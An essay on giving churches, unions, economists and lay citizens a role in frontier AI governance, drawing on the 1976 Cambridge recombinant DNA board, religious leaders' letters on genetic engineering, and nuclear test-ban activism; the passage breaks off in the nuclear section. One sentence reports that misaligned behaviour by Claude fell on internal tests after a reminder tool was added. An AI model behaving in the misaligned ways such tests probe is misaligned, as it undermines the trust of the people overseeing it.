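# Churches, unions and economists in AI policy, and who shaped earlier technologies

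## Who is being asked to take part in decisions about AI, and why

A few companies build the most capable AI systems and make most of the decisions about them, including when to release a model and how it should behave. During 2025 and 2026, popes, trade unions, economists and some of the people building AI argued that others should have a part in these decisions. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, made this argument at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. He was speaking at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, which was about AI.

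Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*, said that people who think computer scientists like himself are best placed to handle AI "are mistaken". He said that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressure and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition", and that sincere intentions do not remove these pressures. He also said that mathematics and programming produce a model, but deciding what character it should have and how it should deal with the world is a matter for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. He then asked the Church three questions: how to share AI's gains beyond the few wealthy countries that develop it, what would let families flourish in a world full of such systems, and what the systems are. On the last question, he said his team keeps finding internal states that work like joy, fear or grief,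 and that he does not know what they mean.

Olah had a stake in the matter. *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put his fortune at just under $8 billion and reported that Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The company was also in a dispute with the US government, because the Pentagon had dropped it from top classified work over the limits it set on use of its models. The Next Web interpreted the speech as a reply in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*. None of this makes his argument wrong. He asked for informed critics and moral voices, but he did not offer anyone outside the industry the power to delay or alter a release.

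*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026), so universities and governments build few of them. *Superintelligence* means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. In a 2025 letter to President Trump, two evangelical leaders described it in lay terms when they opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, which does not change the older meaning.

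A *species-level issue* is one whose outcome affects all of humanity, possibly through extinction or a lasting change in how people live and work. Developers have described AI in these terms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting a passage that "will test who we are as a species". About 350 technologists had signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a brief by the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS, 2024) gave this statement as a reason for ethicists and theologians to get involved. Amodei might not welcome every form of involvement, since he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way".

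Churches, unions, patients' groups and the economics profession are *non-technical institutions*, organised bodies whose standing does not come from building the technology. They want a part in *technology governance*, the laws, contracts, standards, funding decisions and treaties that determine how people develop and use a technology. In March 2026, union and church groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers issued a statement calling for urgent action on AI's economic effects. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that its signatories appealed to economists, policymakers and technology leaders but not the public.

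### Four arguments for a wider circle

One argument for outside scrutiny starts from Olah's remark about pressure. Developers face incentives that can conflict with the public interest even when they mean well, so someone who does not share those incentives has to check their work. Developers have conceded more than once that they face such incentives. *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes Amodei calling AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk". In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

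Agreement between chief executives does not stop the race, however. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) explains why using the stag hunt, a model from game theory. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one of them doubts the others and chases a hare instead, the group loses the stag. On this account, laboratories and governments would all do better at a pace slow enough to make the systems safe, but they race because they do not trust rivals to hold back. They need a witness whom every party believes, and an evaluator hired by a laboratory cannot be that witness.

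The argument from incentives is weaker at its last step. A union or a church is outside a laboratory's incentives but has its own, and criticism alone does not change the race between laboratories. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that frontier AI has no single centre of control and proposes several partly independent bodies, each holding a *lever*, which is a power that makes others respond, such as a vote, a strike, a local by-law or the ability to withhold cooperation. The argument from incentives therefore supports including outsiders who hold levers much better than it supports including those who can only give opinions.

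Olah's other claim, that many of the questions concern values, has an older and fuller version in the political scientist Robert Dahl's work on nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) attacked what he called guardianship. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* summarises this as the principle that only a small minority of citizens is qualified to decide. Dahl reasoned that any serious policy needs moral judgement as well as instrumental knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the world works and what an action would lead to. Specialists have more instrumental knowledge, but their training does not give them better moral judgement, and no single science combines the two.

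Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average (1/3 × 600 = 200), so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. Most people take the certain option, then switch when the same choice is worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. Dahl added that real decisions are harder because usually nobody knows the probabilities. A company faces this problem when it decides whether to release a model with a small and poorly understood chance of severe harm.

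If engineers have no special moral authority, it does not follow that bishops or economists have any. Dahl concluded in favour of democracy, and he distinguished guardianship from authority that citizens delegate and can take back. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long document on the model's values. It argues that openly publishing thoughtful reasons provides transparency, but that only public institutions can supply democratic authorisation. On that view, a church is one of the groups that make their case to the body that decides. Values and facts are also harder to separate than Olah's version suggests, because how much risk to accept depends on how large the risk is, and outsiders usually have to trust someone else's estimate of that.

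People who bear a risk should have a say in it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) derives this principle from the consent of the governed. It treats the ability to withdraw consent as part of consent, so the public would need a way to raise problems together after a system is in use. The principle works well for local risks, such as those from data centres, because the residents near a proposed site are easy to find and ask. Daly notes that data centres' worldwide electricity demand rose 17 per cent in 2025, compared with 3 per cent for electricity demand overall.

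No existing institution can fully satisfy the principle on an issue that affects all of humanity. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that everyone whom nuclear weapons could harm ought to have a say, but that no state contains all those people. A worldwide church crosses borders but represents only part of humanity. The principle also does not specify whether "a say" means a hearing, a vote or a veto. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might speed up also bears a risk from delay.

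Outsiders may also know things that AI laboratories do not. For example, television writers told Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, that a writers' room normally holds ten to twelve people, from someone in a first job up to the showrunner (Kinder and Dews, *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers*, 2025). If a model can draft the script, a studio may keep the experienced writer to polish it and never hire the beginner. Kinder heard similar worries in law, finance and graphic design. She published a warning about the career ladder in November 2024, about six months before Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) treats such lived experience as a form of expertise, and *The Last Vote* (2025) holds that technical measures cannot replace it.

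But Kinder saw the same pattern in an OpenAI dataset on jobs and tasks. A company can often learn what outsiders know from interviews or data without giving them any say. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to treating affected communities as data sources that have no authority over training or deployment. This is a good objection, though it rests more on fairness and accountability than on knowledge.

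### The case against

Outsiders can get the facts wrong, and a rule based on a misunderstanding of a technology may do more harm than no rule. Such mistakes are more likely with frontier AI than in most fields, because the systems change within months and the companies hold much of the evidence. When something goes wrong, specialists need to diagnose it quickly, and sharing the details widely may be dangerous.

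The usual reply is to divide the work between lay people and specialists. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that lay people set out values and acceptable risks before an incident, fix the limits of emergency action, and judge afterwards whether institutions kept to them, while specialists diagnose the incident. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the same division to AI in public spaces, giving residents power over objectives and constraints but not technical settings. Dahl would add that experts misjudge things too. When American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics without special knowledge correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would copy them. Still, the division only works if outsiders can get facts from someone other than the firms they are judging. *Lost in Translation* (2025) observes that the experts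 governments consult on AI often work for its major suppliers or have ties to them.

Participation slows decisions, and this is a more serious objection than its advocates tend to admit. A *moratorium*, a temporary halt to an activity while people decide on rules, postpones the benefits along with the harms, and the people who would have benefited rarely know who they are. In a 2023 manifesto, which Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts with Olah's speech, the investor Marc Andreessen went further and counted "tech ethics" as part of a campaign against technology and life. Participation was slow during the design of an American algorithm for allocating donor kidneys, when patients and donor families joined the doctors and scientists who had dominated the debate. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

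No one could run frontier AI on that timetable. Landemore proposes starting with an online consultation that produces a draft within months, then letting slower citizens' assemblies correct it if time allows. *The urban right to AI* suggests spending on participation in proportion to risk, and weighing that expense against the cost of a harmful deployment. The heads of two leading laboratories have also asked for a slower pace, so the wish for delay can hardly be put down to outsiders' misunderstanding.

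These groups may not represent the wider public. A union exists to defend its members, who may gain from a rule that harms everyone else. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in a review of research on American advocacy organisations, found that people who answer recruitment appeals tend to be the more privileged supporters of a cause, and that advocacy by the poor is much less common. The public may not even agree that outsiders should be involved. *Lost in Translation* mentions polling in which people preferred that AI developers do the regulating.

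Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, defend groups with a stake in the outcome as a normal part of democracy. Members of a lasting association expect to face the same opponents again, so they have a reason to compromise and keep their agreements. A randomly chosen panel lacks this reason because it disbands after it reports. The kidney case, which they take from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, fits their argument because groups with opposed interests had to keep dealing with one another. It offers less support for relying on organised groups where only one takes part.

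The last objection comes mostly from people who favour participation. They worry about *co-optation*, which means drawing a critic into a project so that the critic lends it approval without changing it. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and the model was less biased in some areas. But Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the company's January 2026 constitution, with a handful of outside experts and input from the model. She advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to prototype ways of gathering public input, and says it never grew into anything that matched the company's reach. Governments' reputation for listening to the public is not much better. *Lost in Translation* compares official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

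Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes dialogues with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. After one session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They do not yet know how much of this effect came from the reminder and how much from simply pausing. Anthropic used an idea from outside, but it alone chose which one to try and will choose what to do with the result. Two other papers propose ways to give participants more power over such decisions. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* proposes writing participation into contracts, procurement rules or regulation, and *The Last Vote* proposes giving affected groups a veto over high-risk uses.

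### How to tell whether a group had influence

An outside group can take part for years and change nothing. Four questions help to judge its influence. Did the group get decision-makers to consider its issue, whatever they then decided? Did it change the content of a rule? Did it change the decision itself, for example by stopping a project or getting a government to sign a treaty it would have refused? Did the change last after public attention moved on? A group can succeed on one of these and fail on the rest.

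Andrews and Edwards use a similar list of five: setting the agenda, gaining access to the places where decisions are made, winning favourable policies, shaping how officials carry them out, and shifting the long-term priorities of institutions. Access doesn't count toward any of the four questions, because co-opted groups have it too. Enforcement falls under the question of whether a result lasted, because a rule that officials ignore has not survived in practice.

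Any judgement about a group's influence depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the group. Scholars disagree about how much advocacy matters, and *The Impact of Advocacy on Congressional Action* sets out both positions. One is that organised groups have influence because they control resources and information that politicians want. The other is that politicians need votes, so public opinion might have produced the same law anyway. Paul Burstein's work on American equal-employment laws, which Andrews and Edwards discuss, supports a position in between. White Americans' attitudes were already growing more favourable before the civil rights movement, but the movement made the subject urgent, which helped to bring the laws.

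Nobody can observe what would have happened without a group, but some evidence helps test its claim to have influenced a policy. The claim is weaker if the policy was already moving before the group appeared, and stronger if places with similar public opinion but no such group did nothing. Studies of a single policy field are better at testing rival explanations than broad surveys of organisations, according to Andrews and Edwards, though even there several groups usually push at once and the credit is hard to divide. A group that lost the vote may still have prevented something worse, but that kind of influence leaves little trace.

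Well-known cases can also overstate how often groups succeed in shaping a technology. People remember the citizens' board that reviewed genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, and the AIDS activists who pressed for changes in drug testing, partly because their efforts had some effect. Suppose 100 groups try to shape a technology and ten succeed, but historians write about only eight of the successes and five of the failures. The success rate among those 13 cases is 62 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Few studies avoid this bias. William Gamson used a representative sample in his research on challenging groups, which Andrews and Edwards consider a rare exception, although critics thought his measures of success were too limited.

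Famous cases can show how outsiders gained influence, but not reliably how often they do, because these cases leave out failures. Studying the demands that a successful group lost, and neighbouring places where nobody organised, partly corrects for this.

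## Genetic engineering: a citizens' board in 1976 and a letter from religious leaders in 1980

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a stretch of DNA from one species and splice it into the DNA of another. A bacterium that carries this *recombinant DNA* copies the foreign gene whenever it divides, so researchers can study the gene or use the bacterium to make a drug such as insulin.

Scientists were the first to worry about genetic engineering. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California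 to agree on how to resume them.

Berg chose the guests. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers spoke. No organisation sent a delegate, so nobody represented laboratory technicians or the towns around the laboratories. One French participant regretted the absence of ecologists.

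Science for the People, a watchdog group that included bacterial geneticists, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. The lawyers then told them much the same thing, that the public was paying for the research and would want a say. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. On the last day only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement, which let most work resume with safety precautions. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories that received federal money.

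The scientists had very quickly turned their own agreement into federal policy, so in 1976 people who wanted something different took their case to city hall in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard planned to equip a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical precautions. A P3 laboratory restricts entry and keeps its air pressure low so that air flows in and not out. Some of Harvard's biologists objected to the plan, and a local newspaper took up the story. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard according to Cambridge Day, held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the same day the NIH released its full guidelines.

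Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research before Cambridge did. The argument in Cambridge was louder, and it shifted the focus from national research policy, as at Asilomar, to public health in a crowded city.

Residents picketed with signs reading "No recombination without representation". Councillors asked whether the risk was zero and were unhappy when the scientists answered with probabilities. Jonathan King, a professor at MIT, told the council that people who promised complete safety were the last he would trust with his health. The split among scientists allowed the council to step in. Councillor Saundra Graham said the scientists must be deeply divided if politicians now had to settle the matter.

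After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a citizens' board to study the hazards. The "good faith" moratorium relied on Harvard and MIT to cooperate. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that it left the lower-risk work untouched, although the NIH ranked risks by which organisms it counted as "higher" or "lower" rather than by measured danger. The group also said that Harvard's representatives had drawn up the list of speakers for both hearings, including opponents.

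### Choosing and teaching the board

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to pick the members, and he explained his choice in a letter to the council on 6 August (Sullivan, 1976). Some people had urged him to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. He rejected this too, because the question had reached the council only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken a side. He also saw a problem with letting people who had an interest in the experiments control them.

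So he appointed residents "from different walks of life". They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a scholar of environmental policy and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None did biological research, but the members were not a random sample of the city, and two of them had sat on the council.

Accounts differ on how many members the board had. Cambridge Day gives seven, Time's *Doomsday* gives eight and Science for the People gives nine. Sullivan appointed nine people, all named in his letter, with the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chair. By January, Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* was describing an eight-person board under Daniel Hayes, the original vice-chairman and a former mayor. The city's ordinance refers to an acting health commissioner by that time, so Comunale had probably dropped out,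 leaving eight members to finish the work.

Sullivan asked the board only to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and then to advise the health commissioner. Its remit did not include whether anyone should alter genes at all. The board could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, call for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, and ask to see the plans of the laboratories.

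The members met twice a week for about four months and heard each side in turn, like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, MIT's Phillip Sharp, who later won a Nobel Prize, hosted the board to explain what the university's scientists intended to do. When the board reported, it won praise from both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who led Harvard's biochemistry department and supported it.

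This is good evidence that lay people can get the facts right on a technical subject. Each member had to put in about 100 hours of work, though, and an inquiry run as a jury depends on the advocates who appear before it. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists in favour had the more polished case as well as the existing data.

### The report and the ordinance

The board dated its report 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January 1977. The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. The three-month halt had by then lasted six months. The council rejected Vellucci's request for another 90 days and extended the halt by 30. The extension didn't delay Harvard, whose laboratory would not be ready before May, but it held up MIT, which already had some P3 rooms ready.

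On 7 February Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research altogether. When it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's recommendations, then filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Councillor Barbara Ackermann argued against a ban, saying that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

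The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made them binding on everyone in the city and added several requirements:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the technical staff and at least one outsider to represent the community, whom the city's health policy board would approve.
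- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria (the "EK2" standard) that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Institutions had to check the purity of their bacteria, test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived in their workers' bodies.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among staff and report them to the city.
- Nobody could do experiments that called for more than P3 and EK2 precautions.
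- If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower risk class, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee still had to approve it.

Cambridge could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory, a power that Science for the People had lacked at Asilomar. The city had this power because the work took place within its borders. A council would have much less power over an AI model that a company trains elsewhere and sells everywhere.

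David Clem, one of the councillors, later told GBH News that all they did was rule out germ-warfare research at P4 and hold privately funded research to the NIH's standards. The list contained more than that, although Time also judged the result only slightly stricter than the federal rules. Hayes said that the board took the extra conditions from other groups' reports, and the EK2 rule from a University of Michigan study. Meselson thought that rule was strict enough for P4 work, and he believed no other NIH-funded site applied it at P3.

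### What the board changed

Vellucci and the activists had put the subject on the council's agenda, and the board then changed the rules. It did not stop the research, and its members never set out to. Harvard and MIT took federal money and would have followed the NIH guidelines anyway. In *Splicing Life* (1982), the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine wrote that it had heard private firms were also following them voluntarily, and that nobody had found any physical injury from organisms made by gene splicing. The city's extra precautions therefore probably prevented little harm, though nobody knew that in 1977.

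The board's more important effect may have been to prevent a longer halt to the research. Five of nine councillors had voted for a halt in July, and without a trusted report some of them might have kept voting for one. Clem recalls that sending the question to a committee took it away from councillors who were grandstanding. On that view, the board helped the scientists as much as the public. The laboratories had to accept conditions they would not otherwise have faced, so this was not co-optation, but the activists who wanted a national moratorium got nothing like it.

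By the President's Commission's count, New York, Maryland and five towns copied Cambridge between 1977 and 1979, and a second group of towns around Boston passed laws on commercial work in 1981 and 1982. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The local laws still had some effect in Washington. In early 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered making its guidelines voluntary but decided not to. Some members worried that if the federal government withdrew, states and towns would step in with varied and often more onerous rules.

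The arrangement has also lasted. None of the original board's members sat on the Biohazards Committee that replaced it, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977) describes the new chairman asking them what his committee's role should be. But that committee still exists, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. The current version of the law, City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines.

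### Did the rules help the biotechnology industry?

Cambridge now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and people often credit the ordinance. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) call it the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country and argue that it unexpectedly made the city good for business and anchored the industry there. Scheffler agrees that the local rules enabled the industry.

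MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains how this could work. Investors would fund an exciting discovery, but a young company also needed a building, and a bank lending for construction wanted to know whether the firm would still have its permits and sewer access in ten years. With settled rules, the bank could tell. Unlike federal rules, local rules covered products as well as research.

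The best evidence that companies did not expect the safety rules to hurt them is that some asked for such rules. In the late 1970s the city accidentally left the rules out of its published by-laws, so they had no force. Officials at Biogen, a company Sharp had co-founded, reminded the city to put them back. In nearby towns, left-wing activists and populist mayors asked for such laws at first, and later the state's biotechnology council and property developers did.

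Sharp and Clem both told GBH News that the rules brought companies to Cambridge, but their testimony deserves more caution because both benefited from what happened and were looking back over 50 years. Sharp was speaking about his own company, and Clem became the largest single developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

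The timing does not fit perfectly either. In April 1981 the council extended its rules in a measure aimed mainly at private firms, and only Vellucci voted against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that Biogen had announced plans the previous autumn to come to East Cambridge, so the stricter 1981 rules cannot have attracted it, though the 1977 ordinance may have. Another obvious reason to settle in Cambridge was the presence of Harvard and MIT, whose professors founded some of the leading companies. The industry also grew in California, where some firms looked for places with lighter rules.

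Moderate, predictable rules did not drive the industry away from Cambridge, and they probably made it easier to finance buildings. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that the industry would have gone elsewhere without them, and there is no second city with the same universities and no ordinance to compare. A ban like Vellucci's would presumably have driven the industry away.

No one had demanded the ordinance to attract companies. King had wanted stronger rules, but he now calls the ordinance a step forward for public and occupational health and notes that it did not stop his colleagues from becoming millionaires. Vellucci came round, declaring at the opening of Biogen's laboratory that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

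### The letter to President Carter

The Cambridge board had looked only at whether experiments might make people ill. In 1980 the leaders of three national religious bodies raised the questions it had left out. Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference signed a joint letter dated 20 June, although later official correspondence dated it to July.

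The Supreme Court had just allowed patents on new forms of life. The three leaders accepted that such organisms might cure diseases or consume oil slicks. But they objected that living things reproduce, so nobody can recall them as a company recalls a dangerous chemical. They doubted that companies would set aside profit when deciding how to use these organisms, and feared that somebody would try to "correct" people's minds or societies by genetic means. They said no government body was exercising adequate oversight or dealing with the ethical questions in a major way.

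The religious leaders wanted President Carter to find a way for a broad range of people to consider genetic engineering and advise the government on its role, but they did not ask for a ban. They planned to ask Congress to revise the patent laws, and to ask the government to work out guidelines with other countries and international bodies such as the United Nations. They also promised to study the religious questions themselves.

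Carter's science adviser passed the request to the President's Commission, an existing body of doctors, scientists and others that studied ethics in medicine. The Commission discussed the letter in July, heard witnesses in September and agreed to take on the study. Its legal mandate did not include genetic engineering, and its chairman later wrote that the letter had prompted the work, which is unusually direct evidence that the letter influenced the Commission's agenda. The request was also easy to grant because the Commission already had members, staff and the authority to add topics.

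The Commission first checked the letter's factual claim and found it "well founded". At least 15 federal agencies were or might become involved in genetic engineering, but none was responsible for examining the field as a whole, and the committee meant to coordinate them had become inactive. Two years later the agencies seemed more alert, and the Commission cautiously attributed part of the change to its own attention.

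### What *Splicing Life* accepted and rejected

The Commission asked the three religious bodies to name scholars who could explain what was specifically theological about their concern. The scholars' answer was milder than the letter. They regarded human beings as in some sense co-creators with God, with a duty to use their powers for human benefit, and none argued that gene splicing was wrong in itself. Pope John Paul II took a similar position in October 1982, when he supported gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases and condemned experiments on human embryos.

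This made it easier for the Commission to reject the strongest parts of the letter. It found no "fundamental danger" to world safety or human values in the field's rapid growth, and it said the fear that scientists would remake human beings was exaggerated. It did not accept that crossing the line between species was wrong in itself, because farmers already did so when they bred mules and tangelos. It interpreted the charge of "playing God" as a warning that people do not know enough to foresee the results of what they do. It considered that warning valuable, but not a reason to stop.

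On other points the Commission sided with the religious leaders. The federal system had concentrated on laboratory accidents, and the Commission agreed that someone also had to examine what would happen if the science succeeded. It asked for especially close scrutiny of changes that patients would pass on to their children. It was also uneasy about using genes to enhance healthy people, because nobody could draw a firm line between treatment and improvement.

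It also agreed that experts should not decide such things alone. One of its proposals was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, most of them non-scientists. Whatever form the new body took, the Commission wanted it to be independent of agencies that funded the research, such as the NIH. At a minimum, the new body should be able to force federal agencies to publish its recommendations on regulation and then either adopt them or publicly explain why not.

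The Commission took the religious leaders' ethical questions seriously but did not answer the patent question that had prompted their letter. It said it had no basis for judging patents and trade secrets, and it offered almost nothing on who would own and profit from new forms of life. It also left out laboratory safety because others were already dealing with it.

Congress never created a Genetic Engineering Commission. Federal review of human gene therapy developed instead within an existing advisory committee at the NIH, which also paid for much of the research. In the mid-1980s the committee set up a working group that included ethicists and lawyers, and it published a list of questions about patient selection and consent, as well as safety, for researchers to answer before they treated a patient. By February 1990, Fredrickson records, the full committee was considering whether to extend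 an experiment that put a marker gene into patients, as a step towards new cancer treatments. Doctors began the first approved trial of a gene treatment that September.

This public review of individual trials continued until 2019, when the NIH ended it and left the work to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and local committees. It is hard to say how much of this review to credit to the letter. The committee already had members from outside science before the Commission reported, and Fredrickson had called for a broader version of the committee in January 1982. Someone would have had to review gene therapy even without the letter. The letter's most likely contribution is that the reviewers had a worked-out set of ethical questions several years before the first patient was treated.

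### The 1983 resolution

In June 1983 a larger group of religious leaders signed a resolution calling on Congress to prohibit genetic engineering of the human germline, meaning the eggs, sperm and early embryos through which changes pass to later generations. Jeremy Rifkin, an author and campaigner against biotechnology, wrote the resolution and organised the signatures.

Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* counted some 60 Christian leaders, and the Washington Post counted about 75 signers in all. The signers ranged from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of Sojourners, and included 22 Catholic bishops and the heads of several Protestant denominations. The magazine said that no group so varied had united behind a specific piece of social legislation in the 20th century. Leaders from two of the three bodies behind the 1980 letter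 signed: the president of the National Council of Churches and the vice-president of the US Catholic Conference.

The coalition was broad partly because its members did not agree on what they had signed. Hilts (1983) interviewed several of them for *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*. James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, opposed all gene engineering, even to cure disease. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman said he would not object to work that directly cured a known disease, and a spokesman for the Moral Majority said much the same. The head of the Episcopal Church described the resolution as a way to encourage discussion.

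Alexander Capron, who had been executive director of the President's Commission, criticised the resolution for lumping together treatments that were close at hand with others that were far off. The biologist David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, agreed that nobody was technically ready to alter human heredity, but he opposed a permanent ban and thought the signers had ignored the suffering of children with inherited diseases. He favoured a commission to watch the science, and the Moral Majority's spokesman similarly suggested a federal body to control it. Some signers and some critics were therefore closer to the 1980 letter than to the resolution.

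Congress did not pass the ban. In a policy statement adopted three years later, the National Council of Churches (1986) asked for "extreme caution" about inherited changes but did not call for a ban. The council warmly welcomed gene-based drugs and said that churches had "no privileged wisdom about science as such".

US law has since moved part of the way towards what the resolution asked for. Editing the genes of a human embryo is not a federal crime, and privately funded laboratory research is legal under federal law. But a clinical trial needs the FDA's permission, and in December 2015 Congress used a spending law to bar the agency from considering any trial in which researchers deliberately create or modify an embryo to carry an inheritable change. The ban, which in practice keeps edited embryos out of American clinics, expires with the spending law that contains it, but Congress has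 repeatedly renewed it.

Congress first passed the clause 32 years after the resolution, and a few months after Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos with a new and much easier technique. Religious opposition to embryo research may well have helped the clause pass, but little connects the clause to Rifkin's coalition.

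## Nuclear weapons: scientists, mothers, bishops and the test ban

Before AI, nuclear weapons were the technology people most often described as a threat to humanity. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President John F. Kennedy said both sides in the Cold War had enough nuclear power "to destroy the human race several times over".

Very few people controlled nuclear weapons. In the United States, they were the president, some senior officials, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the bombs. They kept most of the evidence secret. No town could close a test site the way Cambridge could close a laboratory, so critics had to persuade elected leaders that the public would not accept the weapons programme as it stood. In the 1950s they concentrated on testing, which was already exposing people far from the test sites to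 radiation.

### Fallout and the teeth of St. Louis

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US records. The tests scattered radioactive dust, known as fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, called Bravo, had a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one man's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) denied that testing damaged anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout.

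Strontium-90 behaves in the body much like calcium. It falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and their bodies build the strontium into bones and teeth. Researchers could not easily take bone samples from healthy children, so in December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for the baby teeth their children shed. Its booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, explained that the work was urgent because the teeth then falling out held an irreplaceable record of early fallout.

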